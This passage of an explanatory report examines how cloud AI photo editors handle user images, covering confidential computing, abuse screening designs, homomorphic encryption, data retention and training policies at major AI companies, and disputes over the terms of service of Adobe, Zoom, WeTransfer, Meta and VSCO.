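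*Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reported in July that the iPhone shows a permission prompt before it sends data to Google's servers.

### Which photo edits run on these servers

By late 2026, Apple was using Private Cloud Compute to make and edit pictures. Apple (2026) announced in June that its new Image Playground app would create photorealistic images there, and that users could change a picture by describing the edit or brushing over an object. The app's image model also powers Spatial Reframing, a Photos tool that changes a picture's perspective as if the user had moved the camera. Apple released its major 2026 software updates on 14 September.

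Apple is less clear about where two other Photos tools run. Extend adds scenery around a picture, and Clean Up could remove the stranger from the beach photo. Apple says its cloud image model supports "advanced photo-editing tools", but Spatial Reframing is the only Photos tool it names. An auditor could test this by making one edit with each tool and then exporting the report of requests sent to Private Cloud Compute from the iPhone's privacy settings.

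Apple designed the image model for its own chips. The only model it describes as running in Google Cloud is a different one for complex reasoning, so photo edits probably stay on Apple's servers.

Google first used Private AI Compute for Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on Pixel phones, and for summaries in its Recorder app (TechInformed, *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*). Meta uses its own system for message summaries, writing help and Incognito Chat, which lets people talk privately to its AI (PPC Land, *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*). Meta's definition of "messages" includes photos and other media, so Meta could add an image editor without changing the basic design.

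### What users still have to trust

Users have to trust the chipmakers, because the proof depends entirely on the chipmakers' keys and hardware. Meta's white paper excludes attacks in which someone defeats attestation by colluding with a hardware vendor. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server, or in some cases control of its host software, could break protections in widely used confidential computing chips. The chipmakers issued fixes for some flaws but said they had not designed the chips to resist physical attacks.

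Users also have to trust the software on their phones, which checks the server. Apple writes the iPhone's operating system and Meta writes WhatsApp, and an update from either company could remove the check or send a second copy of the photo elsewhere. Researchers can examine the app for such changes, but the server's attestation wouldn't reveal them.

Even if the privacy protections work, the provider learns something about each request. Apple collects the approximate size of the request and response, the feature used and how long the job took. If users choose to share device analytics, Apple may also collect data on overall trends in the content its AI features process, using methods meant to protect individuals.

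Whether a provider can keep its promise to erase data depends on what it uses the system for. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a commentary by a security company, pointed out that Apple's promise could hold if its servers only ran models, but not if they also trained them, because training retains information from the data. Apple says it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data.

Software on a protected server can also send out any data its developer allows it to. When Meta's AI searches the web, it writes a query of up to 100 characters and sends it to Meta in readable form, without the user's identity. Users can see the query and turn web search off. A screening program could send out an abuse report in much the same way.

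### Three ways to handle abuse

A provider could build a confidential photo editor with no screening, with screening that only refuses the job, or with screening that releases a report when it finds a match. Each discloses something different:

| Design | What the user learns | What the provider learns | What NCMEC and the police learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | The result of the edit | Technical details, such as the size and time of the request | Nothing |
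| Refuse the job | That the server refused the edit | The same technical details, which might reveal the refusal | Nothing |
| Report a match | Possibly nothing until the provider acts on the account | The flagged image, why the server flagged it and whose account it came from | What the provider reports, usually after a person has reviewed the image |

**No screening** would be legal in the US and would let the provider make the simplest promise to users. But someone could use the editor to alter abuse images or undress people in ordinary photos without the provider knowing. In the EU, the provider would still need safeguards against making such images, such as training the model not to produce them.

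**Refusing the job** lets the provider block abuse without seeing anyone's photos. The server can check the prompt, the upload and the result, and then erase all three whether or not it completes the edit. If a classifier wrongly flagged 10,000 harmless photos, as in the earlier example, the server would refuse to edit them, but no reviewer would see them.

When the server refuses a job, the error message it returns is much smaller than an edited photo. A provider that records response sizes might therefore be able to tell which jobs the server refused, even though it can't read them. The server could prevent this by adding meaningless data to make every response the same size and taking the same time over each.

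The user also finds out that the check failed, and could use this to test which pictures pass. A confidential editor could limit attempts and give the same vague error for every kind of failure, but a patient user could still learn something about the filter.

Refusal works best when the harm comes from the edit itself. If someone asks the editor to undress a classmate in a photo, a refusal keeps the editor from producing that image. Refusing to edit existing CSAM stops only the alteration. The person keeps the original, and investigators learn nothing about the child in it.

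It isn't settled whether a match inside the server would give a US provider "actual knowledge" of CSAM and so require a report. A provider that can't see the match has a good argument that it doesn't know, but a prosecutor might call the design deliberate avoidance. A company planning such a system would therefore need legal advice.

**Reporting a match** could help investigators find children who are being abused, but a useful report has to identify the account, and anonymous tokens and relays are meant to hide who sent a photo. The app could put the account details in a sealed part of the request, which the server would open only after a match. The provider would then have added an identity system to a service it had designed to work without one, and would need to explain this to users.

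False positives would also expose private photos. With the same classifier, about 10,000 harmless photos would leave the protected server. A second check inside the server could greatly reduce that number, as it could on an ordinary server.

The provider couldn't easily copy Apple's threshold of about 30 matches per account, because a server that erases everything after each session can't keep a count between sessions. The phone would have to carry the count in a form the user couldn't read or change, or the provider would have to store it using something like private set intersection, the method in Apple's 2021 design.

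With server-side scanning, users can't see which list of images the server uses. Confidential computing helps because the server can prove which list and software it uses, so a government couldn't secretly add images to the list for one country. Outsiders would still depend on auditors to check the images on the list.

A provider could therefore report abuse and keep its promise, but only if the promise included the exception. For example, "Nobody but you can see your photo unless our software flags it as child sexual abuse material" could be true, and researchers could check much of it. Without the exception, the promise would be false, but users might reasonably find it much less attractive with the exception included.

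### What Apple, Google and Meta say about screening

All three companies make promises that appear to rule out automatic reports. Apple says that nobody, including Apple, can access the personal data in a request. Google says that no user data leaves the protected system "without explicit user intent or action". Meta says that using Private Processing doesn't make messages available to Meta, WhatsApp or anyone else.

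These providers say much less about whether they refuse abusive requests. Apple's design seems closest to refusing them. Apple describes "guardrail models" that help keep its AI within its safety rules, but doesn't say whether they check uploaded photos for CSAM. It also puts a hidden watermark in images that it generates or edits with AI, which could help someone identify a fake later but wouldn't stop the user from making it.

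Google's technical paper doesn't mention screening for abuse. The company's announcement, *Private AI Compute*, says the system adds protection to "our existing AI safeguards", but doesn't explain what those safeguards check or what happens when they find something.

Meta gives the clearest evidence of checks inside the protected system. Its white paper says that some models may classify what users send, and that Meta can't see even how much data passes to and from those models, because the amount could reveal the results. The public log has entries for "thresholds for integrity checks" and an "integrity database", and "integrity" is Meta's usual term for work against harmful content. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed the system, examined the instructions for an "Output Guard" model.

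The white paper doesn't describe what the database contains or what happens after a match. If Meta can't observe the result, the system can presumably refuse a request or change the answer, but can't report the user to Meta. Meta should give WhatsApp users a clearer explanation than a few names in a software log.

### Searching photos without decrypting them

Confidential computing decrypts the photo inside a protected part of the server. With homomorphic encryption, the server never decrypts the photo. It computes on the encrypted data, and only the user's device can decrypt the result.

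A toy version shows how this is possible. Suppose the phone's secret key is 101 and it wants to hide the numbers 3 and 4. It adds a different multiple of 101 to each:

- 3 + (47 × 101) = 4,750
- 4 + (12 × 101) = 1,216

The server has to multiply each of its own numbers, 2 and 5, by the matching number from the phone and add the results. It calculates (2 × 4,750) + (5 × 1,216) = 15,580 and sends this back. The phone divides by 101 and keeps the remainder, 26. This is the right answer, because (2 × 3) + (5 × 4) = 26, but the server never saw the 3, the 4 or the 26.

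This version would be easy to break, so real systems add a little random noise to the encrypted numbers to protect the key. The noise grows with each calculation, and if it grows too large, the phone can't recover the answer.

Apple uses homomorphic encryption in Enhanced Visual Search, which it introduced in 2024 to help people find photos of landmarks. The phone picks out a part of a photo that may show a landmark and turns that part into a list of numbers describing its appearance. It encrypts the list and sends it to Apple's server, which compares it with similar lists for known landmarks, using the same kind of multiplication and addition as the toy example. The phone decrypts the resulting scores and chooses the best match. The user can then find a photo of the Eiffel Tower, for example, by searching for that name, but Apple doesn't learn what was in the picture.

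To speed up the search, the phone indicates which section of the landmark database the server should use. This could give Apple a hint about the photo, so Apple sends requests through a relay that hides the phone's internet address and has the phone mix in fake searches.

This design wouldn't help a provider report abuse. If the server compared an encrypted photo with a list of CSAM, only the user's phone could read the result, so the server couldn't even refuse the job on its own if the photo matched.

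### The dispute over Apple's default setting

Apple turned Enhanced Visual Search on by default. In December 2024, the software developer Jeff Johnson objected that his devices were sending Apple information derived from his photos without his permission. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, was also frustrated to learn about the feature only after it was running on his phone.

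Apple had published a technical explanation and let users turn the feature off. Its defenders could fairly say that the encryption kept Apple from seeing the photos. But few people read cryptography papers, and users who found the setting months later couldn't undo the searches their phones had already made.

The critics had a good point even if the encryption had no flaws. Many people assume that a photo they haven't shared stays on their phone, and they may want to decide whether any data computed from it leaves, however well Apple protects that data. Apple could have asked for permission once, when the user first searched for a landmark. It later asked for permission to use Google's servers, which shows that such a question can fit into an ordinary phone feature.

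### Why homomorphic encryption can't yet run a large image editor

Comparing short lists of numbers takes few steps, but a large image model performs trillions of multiplications, and many steps depend on earlier results. The noise builds up over these steps, so the server has to keep reducing it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

In 2022, Eunsang Lee and colleagues ran a small image classifier on encrypted pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Their improved method took about 38 minutes per picture. On an unencrypted picture, the same classifier needs about 41 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second.

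An early version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, needs roughly 17 trillion multiplications for one 512-by-512 picture made in 25 steps, or about 400,000 times as many. At the speed Lee and colleagues achieved, that would take about 30 years. This is only a rough estimate, because computing time doesn't rise exactly in line with the number of multiplications. Newer methods and chips are faster, but even a system 1,000 times as fast would need about 11 days for a picture much smaller than a typical phone photo.

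## Setting retention periods and limits on training

Most cloud editors still work on photos that the provider can read, so users' privacy depends on how long the provider keeps each photo and how else it uses it. An edit takes seconds, but the companies behind the leading AI assistants may keep an uploaded image for months or years. How long they keep it can change if software flags the image, the user rates the result or someone sues the company.

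### Why copies remain after an edit

A provider may hold several copies of the same photo, each for a different reason:

- A cache holds the upload for a short time, such as the 24 hours Adobe allows for Firefly's business customers.
- A history lets users return to earlier work.
- Abuse logs help the provider detect misuse.
- In the US, a provider has to preserve what it reports to NCMEC.
- A court can order a company to keep evidence for a lawsuit.

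Users can usually delete only what is in their history, and even that may take more than one step. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, updated in early November 2026, ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately from the chat, in a section called Library or Space. Someone who edits the beach photo in ChatGPT and then deletes the chat may still have the photo stored there. OpenAI schedules the deleted chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the user's account or has to keep it for security or legal reasons.

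An editor's delete button should remove both copies, or at least tell the user where the other one is.

### Preserving reported images for a year

Until 2024, a US provider that reported suspected CSAM to NCMEC had to preserve the contents of the report for 90 days. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, extended this to one year. The change gives police more time to get a warrant before the provider deletes the evidence.

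The duty to preserve content starts when the provider reports it. If a reviewer decides that a flagged photo is harmless and the provider never reports it, this law doesn't require the provider to keep it. But a report about one photo can also require the provider to preserve "comingled content", meaning other accessible files, possibly including ordinary family pictures, that may give context about the reported material or person.

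The provider may keep reported material longer than a year, but only to reduce or prevent the online sexual exploitation of children. The Act sets no end date for this longer storage, so the provider needs to set its own.

Providers must also store the material in line with the cybersecurity framework of NIST, the US standards agency. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the amended law, *Title 18, §2258A*, they must also limit who can open the files. Congress set stricter rules for contractors that store such images for NCMEC. These contractors must give access to as few employees as possible, use end-to-end encryption or an equivalent, and undergo an independent security audit every year. An ordinary editing company doesn't have to follow these rules, but they would be a good model for storing the photos it reports.

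### When a court made OpenAI keep deleted chats

A court can override a company's deletion promise, as ChatGPT users learned in 2025. The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI wanted it to keep users' chats as possible evidence. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that OpenAI had been preserving deleted and temporary chats since mid-May.

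The order covered people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as API customers without a Zero Data Retention agreement, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI stored their data separately and allowed only a small legal and security team to open it, and only for legal purposes. The company called the demand an overreach and appealed.

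OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but in October the company said it would keep storing some user data from April to September because The New York Times still wanted it preserved. The stored data probably goes back to April because chats deleted then were still within the 30-day deletion period when the order arrived. It no longer included conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. An American who deleted a photo that summer, expecting it to be gone within 30 days, may therefore have had a copy on OpenAI's servers months later.

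The judge excluded ChatGPT Enterprise from the order. Zero Data Retention customers were also unaffected, because OpenAI had not stored their prompts or answers. An editing service that never stores unflagged photos would similarly have none to preserve, although a court could still try to make it start storing them.

### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini treat uploaded images

The table below covers personal accounts. Its ChatGPT entries draw on the November retention article, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (18 May 2026) and *How your data is used to improve model performance* (August 2026), and an article that OpenAI updated in early December. The figures for Claude come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (July 2026 version), and the training rules for Claude come from *Is my data used for model training?* (August version). The Gemini app entries come from Google's *Gemini Apps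 Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated in October.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After a safety flag | May be longer if OpenAI bans the content or account; no period given | Up to 2 years for the chat and 7 years for safety scores | Up to 3 years if a person reviews the chat; some data may stay longer to prevent abuse |
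| Human review | For abuse, security, support and legal matters, and to improve models unless the user opts out | Flagged chats may go to a safety review | Some chats to improve services; others to prevent abuse |
| Training | On by default | On unless the user turns it off | On while the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| What opting out covers | New conversations | Future training on old and new chats | Future chats |

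Google deletes Gemini chats on a schedule by default, while OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them. Gemini's default is better for someone who never opens the settings. But if a human reviewer has seen a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, but this does little to hide who is in a family photo.

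All three companies offer a more private kind of chat that they don't use for ordinary training. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, and OpenAI may keep temporary ChatGPT conversations for up to 30 days. Google warns that people may still review temporary chats to protect users or the company.

Anthropic may keep a safety score for seven years, which is a long time, particularly if the software was wrong. The score could outlast the photo that caused it by five years, and Anthropic doesn't give a shorter period for chats that a reviewer clears. OpenAI's policy isn't necessarily better for users, since it gives no time limit for keeping banned content.

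Anthropic has also changed its training default. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains that the company used to train on chats only if users opted in, but now does so unless they opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) describes the same arrangement as training "if you choose to allow us to" and gives 8 October 2025 as its effective date. ChatGPT users have to look for a switch called "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*.

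Opting out does not undo training that has already happened. When a person opts out, Anthropic stops using their earlier chats in future training, but does not remove them from training runs already under way or from models already trained.

Rating an answer can also override the user's choice. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out gives a thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years. If Keep activity is off, Google still collects the last 24 hours of a user's chats, including uploads, when they send feedback, and may keep them for three years. If a parent complains that Gemini edited a medical photo badly, Google could keep the photo for three years instead of 72 hours.

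The rules vary between products even within one company. Flow, Google's tool for making AI images and video, keeps uploads until the user deletes them, according to a Google notice (2026) that took effect in May.

### What "we do not train on your content" can leave out

A company can keep this promise and still learn from users' photos, depending on what it means by "train" and "content".

Adobe's content analytics is separate from its training of Firefly. In its content analytics FAQ, Adobe (2023) said it might combine customers' files and use them "to train our algorithms" and so improve its products. Adobe could therefore truthfully say it hadn't trained Firefly on a customer's photo, even if it had used the photo to train other algorithms.

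Adobe users can turn off content analytics in their account's privacy settings without losing any features. But Adobe said it might still analyze their files to improve features that depend on this kind of analysis, such as Photoshop's Content-Aware Fill. It limited human review to a few situations, such as when software had removed everything identifiable. A reviewer might then see the outlines of people on a beach but not their faces. Adobe's FAQ dates from December 2023, so these rules may have changed.

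Google promises in its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* that "we don't train any generative AI models outside of Google Photos" with personal data from the service. This does not rule out using that data to train generative models within Google Photos, or other kinds of models anywhere.

The promise weakens if the user connects Google Photos to another Google service, such as Gemini. Google says it still won't train outside models directly on the pictures and audio in the library, but it may train on "summaries, inferences, and generated media" based on them. For the beach photo, a summary might be "two children on holiday with their grandmother". Google Photos can also infer the ages and locations of people who appear often. An AI-edited version of the photo might count as generated media, though Google doesn't define the term there.

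If the user shares the photo itself with Gemini, the Gemini notice applies instead. If the "Keep activity" setting is on, Google may use the photo to improve its services, with help from human reviewers.

Google puts its promise near the top of the page, next to a general warning that other services have their own policies, and explains the exception for summaries much further down. A designer who wants a short promise to be reliable should apply it to everything the provider derives from a photo, including captions, guesses about people and edited versions.

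### Training the abuse detector on flagged photos

Retention and training limits are harder to set for safety detectors, because the photos that would improve them most are often the ones their owners most want deleted. A classifier that mistakes a parent's medical photo for abuse needs training on such errors, and the provider's own false positives are the most realistic examples. Better training could spare other parents a wrongful report and help find children who are still being abused.

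But the parent whose rash photo the classifier wrongly flagged would be worse off, because the provider would keep that photo longer than other people's and use it for training, perhaps after the parent had opted out. A training set of confirmed CSAM would require the provider to keep many abuse images, which survivors such as the Phoenix 11 would have reason to oppose.

Of the three AI companies, Anthropic describes this use most clearly. It says it may use flagged conversations to improve its detection, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team". It lists this separately from the user's choice about training, so opting out apparently doesn't prevent it.

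Google mentions "updating safety classifiers and model filters" in its explanation of why it may process Gemini data under EU and UK law. It also says that if Keep activity is off and the user sends no feedback, it won't train its AI models on future chats but will still use them to protect people. A safety classifier is an AI model, so it's unclear whether Google would train one on those chats. OpenAI says it uses content to prevent misuse and may keep banned content to protect its services, but doesn't say whether this includes training a detector.

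A provider can make some improvements without keeping the photos. If it records each classifier score and the reviewer's decision, it can tell if too many harmless images score just above the threshold, and raise the threshold if so. Hashes can help detect known material. The US law on sharing technical details from NCMEC reports allows hashes but excludes the images, as Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2258C* shows. But a provider can't use either method to teach a classifier to recognize a rash.

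When a reviewer clears a photo that was flagged by mistake, the fairest approach is for the provider to explain the mistake to the photo's owner and ask permission to train on it. If the owner refuses or doesn't reply, the provider deletes it. Many parents would probably say no, so the detector would improve more slowly, but the provider wouldn't have to make an exception to its training promise for innocent users.

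Asking someone who uploaded confirmed CSAM for permission to train a detector on it would make little sense. The REPORT Act lets providers keep reported material longer to prevent child exploitation, a purpose that arguably covers improving a detector. But the Act doesn't mention training, so a provider would need legal advice before using the material this way.

### Separate stores with separate deadlines

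Anthropic's policy for business customers of its most capable models, whose data it keeps for 30 days, is a useful starting point. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log the reviewers can't change. After 30 days, the system deletes the data automatically unless software has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

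A photo editor could go further and use a separate store for each purpose. Apart from the one-year legal duty, the periods in this table are only suggestions:

| Store | What it holds | Who can open it | When the provider deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy | The upload and the result | Editing and screening software | When the edit ends, or within an hour if it fails |
| History | Results the user chose to save | The user | Within 30 days of the user deleting them |
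| Abuse log | Time, account and screening result, but no image | Security staff | After 30 days |
| Safety review | Flagged images | A few trained reviewers | After 7 days, unless the provider reports the image or the user appeals |
| Reported material | What the provider must preserve after a report | Named legal and child-safety staff | One year after the report |
| Court orders | What a court has told the provider to keep | Named legal staff | When the order ends |
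| Training | Photos whose owners agreed | The training team | After a year, or sooner if the owner withdraws permission |

When the provider keeps separate stores, the training team's accounts can't open the safety store. In a single database, an engineer assembling a training set could include flagged photos by accident, and staff might apply the longest retention period to every photo because that is simpler.

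Outsiders can't easily verify that a provider has deleted a photo, because the provider could always have another copy. But the provider can make its normal deletion process testable. It can encrypt each stored photo with a different key and destroy that key when the deadline passes, which also makes any copies in backups unreadable. A tamper-proof log can record when each key was destroyed. An independent auditor could then upload test photos, including harmless ones that the classifier is likely to flag, and look for them in every store after the deadline.

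The provider will need to keep some record of what it has deleted. OpenAI, for example, keeps a record of users' erasure requests to show that it complied. An editor's deletion log should identify each photo by a random number rather than its hash, since a hash can reveal something about the picture.

### Following two photos through the system

Suppose that on 7 December 2026 one user uploads the beach photo and another uploads the photo of a toddler's rash, and neither user has agreed to training.

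The screening software finds nothing wrong with the beach photo. The model removes the stranger, the app downloads the result, and the server destroys the key to its working copy. The abuse log records the time, the account and the fact that the photo passed, and keeps this entry until 6 January. The user saves the result to their history but deletes it on 20 December, so the provider has until 19 January to destroy the key to the saved copy. No reviewer sees the photo, and it never enters the training store.

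The classifier flags the rash photo. The server moves it to the safety store, destroys the working copy and notifies the parent that it couldn't complete the edit. A reviewer opens the photo on 9 December, and the access log records the reviewer's identity.

If the reviewer recognizes the image as a medical photo, the provider lets the parent try the edit again and asks for permission to train on the image. If the parent doesn't answer, the server deletes the photo on 14 December. The provider keeps the classifier's score and the reviewer's decision in the abuse log until 6 January, but marks the entry as a mistake so that it doesn't count against the parent later.

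If the reviewer instead mistakes the photo for abuse and reports it that day, the provider has to preserve it until 9 December 2027. The parent might appeal with a doctor's letter, and the police might close the case by March. The provider should then restore the account and tell NCMEC about the mistake, but it can't delete the photo yet because the REPORT Act makes no exception for mistaken reports. Until the preservation period ends, only the named legal and child-safety staff can open the photo, and nobody can use it for training. When the period ends, the server destroys the key and the provider tells the parent that the photo is gone, unless the police or a court have required the provider to keep it longer.

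## Writing terms that match what the service does

Once a provider has decided what to inspect, keep and train on, it has to describe those decisions accurately. Since 2023, Adobe, Zoom, WeTransfer, Meta and the photo app VSCO have all faced complaints about how they described theirs. Users mostly objected to the rights the companies had reserved, which often went beyond what the companies said they were doing.

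### How a pop-up set off the Adobe dispute

*Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash* (Thacker, 2024) reports that Adobe changed its General Terms of Use on 17 February 2024, but most users didn't notice until June. That month, Adobe used a pop-up in its apps to tell them that it could access their content "through both automated and manual methods, such as for content review". The pop-up didn't explain what Adobe would look at or why, and its only button was "Accept and Continue". AppleInsider pointed out that people who refused would lose access to software they were still paying for.

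The contract changed less than the pop-up suggested. TechRadar's *Adobe made a small change to its terms and conditions* reported that Adobe had replaced "we will only access" with "we may access", and described this as a move toward open-ended permission. The new clause, quoted in PetaPixel's *Photographers Outraged by Adobe’s New Privacy and Content Terms*, still allowed access "only in limited ways, and only as permitted by law", but Adobe had left that limit out of the pop-up.

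Some of the users' fears had more basis in the terms than others:

| Fear | What the terms allowed | What Adobe said it did |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe's staff could look at users' files | Yes, for support, security and enforcing the terms, among other reasons | People might review files on its servers, for example after software flagged them |
| Adobe could inspect confidential work stored only on a laptop | Arguably yes, because "Content" included anything people made with Adobe's software | It didn't scan files stored on the device |
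| Adobe could train Firefly on users' work | Unclear, because Adobe could use machine learning to improve its services and the disputed clauses didn't exclude generative AI | It had never trained generative AI on customers' content |
| Adobe would own users' work | No, users kept ownership | It would never claim ownership |

The fear about confidential work was particularly reasonable, because a designer who had promised to keep a client's unreleased advertisement secret could read the contract as letting Adobe's staff open the file. Adobe promised in a separate FAQ not to analyze files on users' devices, but in the pop-up it asked users to accept only the contract.

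In one of Adobe's first replies, senior executive Scott Belsky wrote on X that the company didn't train generative AI on customers' content, but that there were "probably circumstances" in which its terms allowed some access. Users seized on the word "probably". PetaPixel's *Adobe Responds to ‘Terms of Use’ Controversy* (2024) describes the fuller explanation Adobe published on 6 June. Adobe said it needed access to run its software, provide cloud features and screen files on its servers for illegal or abusive material.

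Four days later, Adobe promised to rewrite the terms. Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change* (2024) quotes Adobe's pledge to put its statement about AI training into the contract, which would make it a "legal obligation". This was an improvement, because a blog post can reassure people without giving them contractual rights.

Adobe published the new terms on 18 June. It now distinguished local files from cloud files, listed the situations in which people could review cloud files, and promised not to train generative AI on either kind unless the user submitted the work to Adobe Stock. It also added plain-English summaries. In *Adobe’s Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve*, Belsky told PetaPixel that people had been "justifiably concerned". Even so, most of the more than 500 replies to Adobe's announcement were negative, and Thacker noted that some users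 didn't believe the company.

### Zoom's two rewrites in a week

Zoom had a similar dispute in August 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Zoom's new terms let it use "Service Generated Data", such as records of how people used the product, for any purpose, including AI training. The Verge Today describes another clause that gave Zoom a perpetual license to use customers' own content for purposes including machine learning and AI.

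Many people concluded that Zoom could train AI on their calls, and the second clause gave them good reason to. On 7 August, Zoom added a promise not to train its models on audio, video or chat content without the customer's consent. But UC Today reported that administrators and account owners decided whether to turn on the new AI features. If a company's administrator agreed, it wasn't clear what choice a guest on one of its calls would have.

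Zoom removed the condition on 11 August. Boise State University's *Zoom is not using your university data to train AI* (2023) quotes the new promise, which rules out training AI on calls, chats, shared screens and attachments, even with consent. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) shows the same sentence in Zoom's terms in July 2026.

Under these terms, Zoom (2023) still takes a perpetual license to customers' content, but only for five listed uses, such as providing the service or complying with the law. One of the five is any use that follows Zoom's privacy statement, so readers have to check that document too. The training promise covers customers' communications but doesn't mention Service Generated Data.

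### WeTransfer's clause about content moderation

In June 2025, WeTransfer (2025), a service for sending large files, published terms due to take effect in August. They gave the company a perpetual license to use people's files for "operating, developing, commercializing, and improving" its service or new technologies. This included improving machine learning models for content moderation.

Users feared that WeTransfer would train AI on their confidential work or exploit it commercially, and some threatened a boycott. The wording of the terms supported the fear about AI training, at least for moderation models. The fear of commercial use was also reasonable, because the license covered "commercializing" new services and allowed WeTransfer to modify, distribute and publicly display the files.

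WeTransfer replied on 15 July that it didn't use AI to process the files people sent. According to PPC Land (2025), the company also said it had included the disputed language to allow for AI moderation in the future. It had tried to disclose a possible safety measure but had put it in the same license as its commercial plans.

In the version WeTransfer (2025) published that day, the license is no longer perpetual and doesn't mention machine learning or commercial use. It still covers "operating, developing, and improving the Service", and the company can still use people and software to look for violations. The new clause is easier to read but doesn't rule out AI training. Digital Camera World's *Is WeTransfer using your photos to train AI?* (2025) told photographers they could stop worrying, but that reassurance depended more on the company's statement than on the contract.

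By August 2026, the summary at the top of WeTransfer's *Terms of Service* (2026) included the line "You own your content. Always." This line covers only ownership, and a person who owns a photo may still have licensed a company to train on it.

### Meta's exception for edited photos

In June 2025, Facebook began asking users to let Meta process photos from their phones in the cloud, including photos they had never posted. Meta would upload a selection and suggest collages or AI edits. Hyperallergic's *New Meta AI Feature Raises Photo Privacy Concerns* reported that people who tapped "Allow" also accepted Meta's AI terms, which let Meta analyze faces in the photos and use personal information to improve its AI.

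Users worried that Meta would train on their private photos. Meta replied that the feature was optional and that it didn't use the photos to improve AI models "in this test". It gave no on-the-record answer about whether it would do so later.

Meta launched the feature more widely in the US and Canada that October. PetaPixel's *Meta Wants Its AI to Learn From Your Camera Roll* quotes Meta's new promise not to use these photos to improve its AI "unless you choose to edit this media with our AI tools, or share". A Meta spokesperson confirmed that uploading photos to get suggestions wouldn't trigger the exception, but editing a suggestion with AI or publishing it could.

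This exception covers much of what the feature is for. Someone who accepts a suggestion to remove a stranger from a beach photo may also be letting Meta train on the picture. With a notice on the edit button, they would learn this while they could still change their mind.

### VSCO's different rules for paying members

In May 2026, the photographer Simon Migaj drew attention to VSCO's license, which is perpetual and irrevocable. The license covers the name, voice and likeness of anyone in a picture and lets VSCO use "certain Content" to train AI. Photographers worried about how this would affect their work and the people they photographed.

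In PetaPixel's *VSCO Terms of Use Explained* (2026), VSCO's chief executive, Eric Wittman, said the company didn't train AI on paying subscribers' content or license it to third parties. But it might train on photos that non-paying members posted publicly, which they could avoid only by paying or not posting publicly. VSCO's general counsel said the company needed the rights to people's likenesses to display and feature photos, and didn't claim to own them.

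Wittman's answer was unusually direct, but the disputed clause doesn't distinguish between paying and non-paying members, and it refers readers to a separate document for details. New terms that took effect on 22 June kept substantially the same license. VSCO should also explain what happens to old photos when a member stops paying, since "paying subscribers" could mean people who paid when they uploaded a photo or people who are paying now.

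### Faults that keep coming back

WeTransfer and VSCO each used one license for several purposes. Wittman defended this by saying any platform that displays users' photos needs a perpetual license that it can pass on to others. A provider needs permission to copy a photo to its servers or show a thumbnail, but it can ask for much less than VSCO does. Consumer Reports' *Photoshop of Horrors* found that Canva, a design service, limited its license to what it needed to provide the service. Canva's license was perpetual only for content in designs users had shared. Adobe now has separate licenses for running its services and for improving them, and describes neither as perpetual.

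The phrase "improve our services" could mean fixing a crash, adjusting an abuse detector or training an image generator. Adobe's second license is clearer because it covers only internal analysis of how people use its products and of characteristics such as file type. But "such as" lets Adobe analyze characteristics the license doesn't name, so a stricter provider would list every kind of analysis it does.

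When Meta was testing its feature, it also said that it didn't "currently" train on the photos. Even if a statement like this is true, users can't count on it being true next month. If a provider isn't ready to rule something out permanently, it can promise to ask users before applying a new policy to photos it already holds.

Summaries can also promise more than the contract does. Adobe tells users in a summary that it needs a license to improve its products "when you choose to help us". Under the binding terms, however, it may analyze users' cloud files unless they opt out, and PetaPixel found in 2024 that the setting allowing this was on by default. Adobe warns that its summaries aren't legally binding, but someone who read only the summary would have no reason to look for the setting.

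A user can also miss an exception in a separate document. Adobe says it won't use people's work for marketing under its main operating license. But under its generative AI terms, anyone who submits a result to the Firefly gallery gives Adobe a perpetual license to use both the result and the original input for marketing. A parent who submitted an edited beach photo could be licensing the unedited picture of the children too. Adobe should state this clearly on the submission button.

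Adobe made matters worse in June 2024 by asking people to accept the terms before explaining them. It published a comparison of the old and new wording only after the backlash began. A provider could put such a comparison in the pop-up and give people time to download their files if they decide to leave.

Bloomberg Government's *Privacy, AI Fears Jolt Companies to Rewrite Legal Terms of Use* (2025) reports that lawyers now often test drafts with communications and marketing staff. This should make terms easier to read, but the engineers who know where the photos go should check them too.

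### How few people read or understand the terms

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 US adults, 56% said they frequently clicked "agree" without reading privacy policies. Experiments suggest that the problem is at least as bad in practice.

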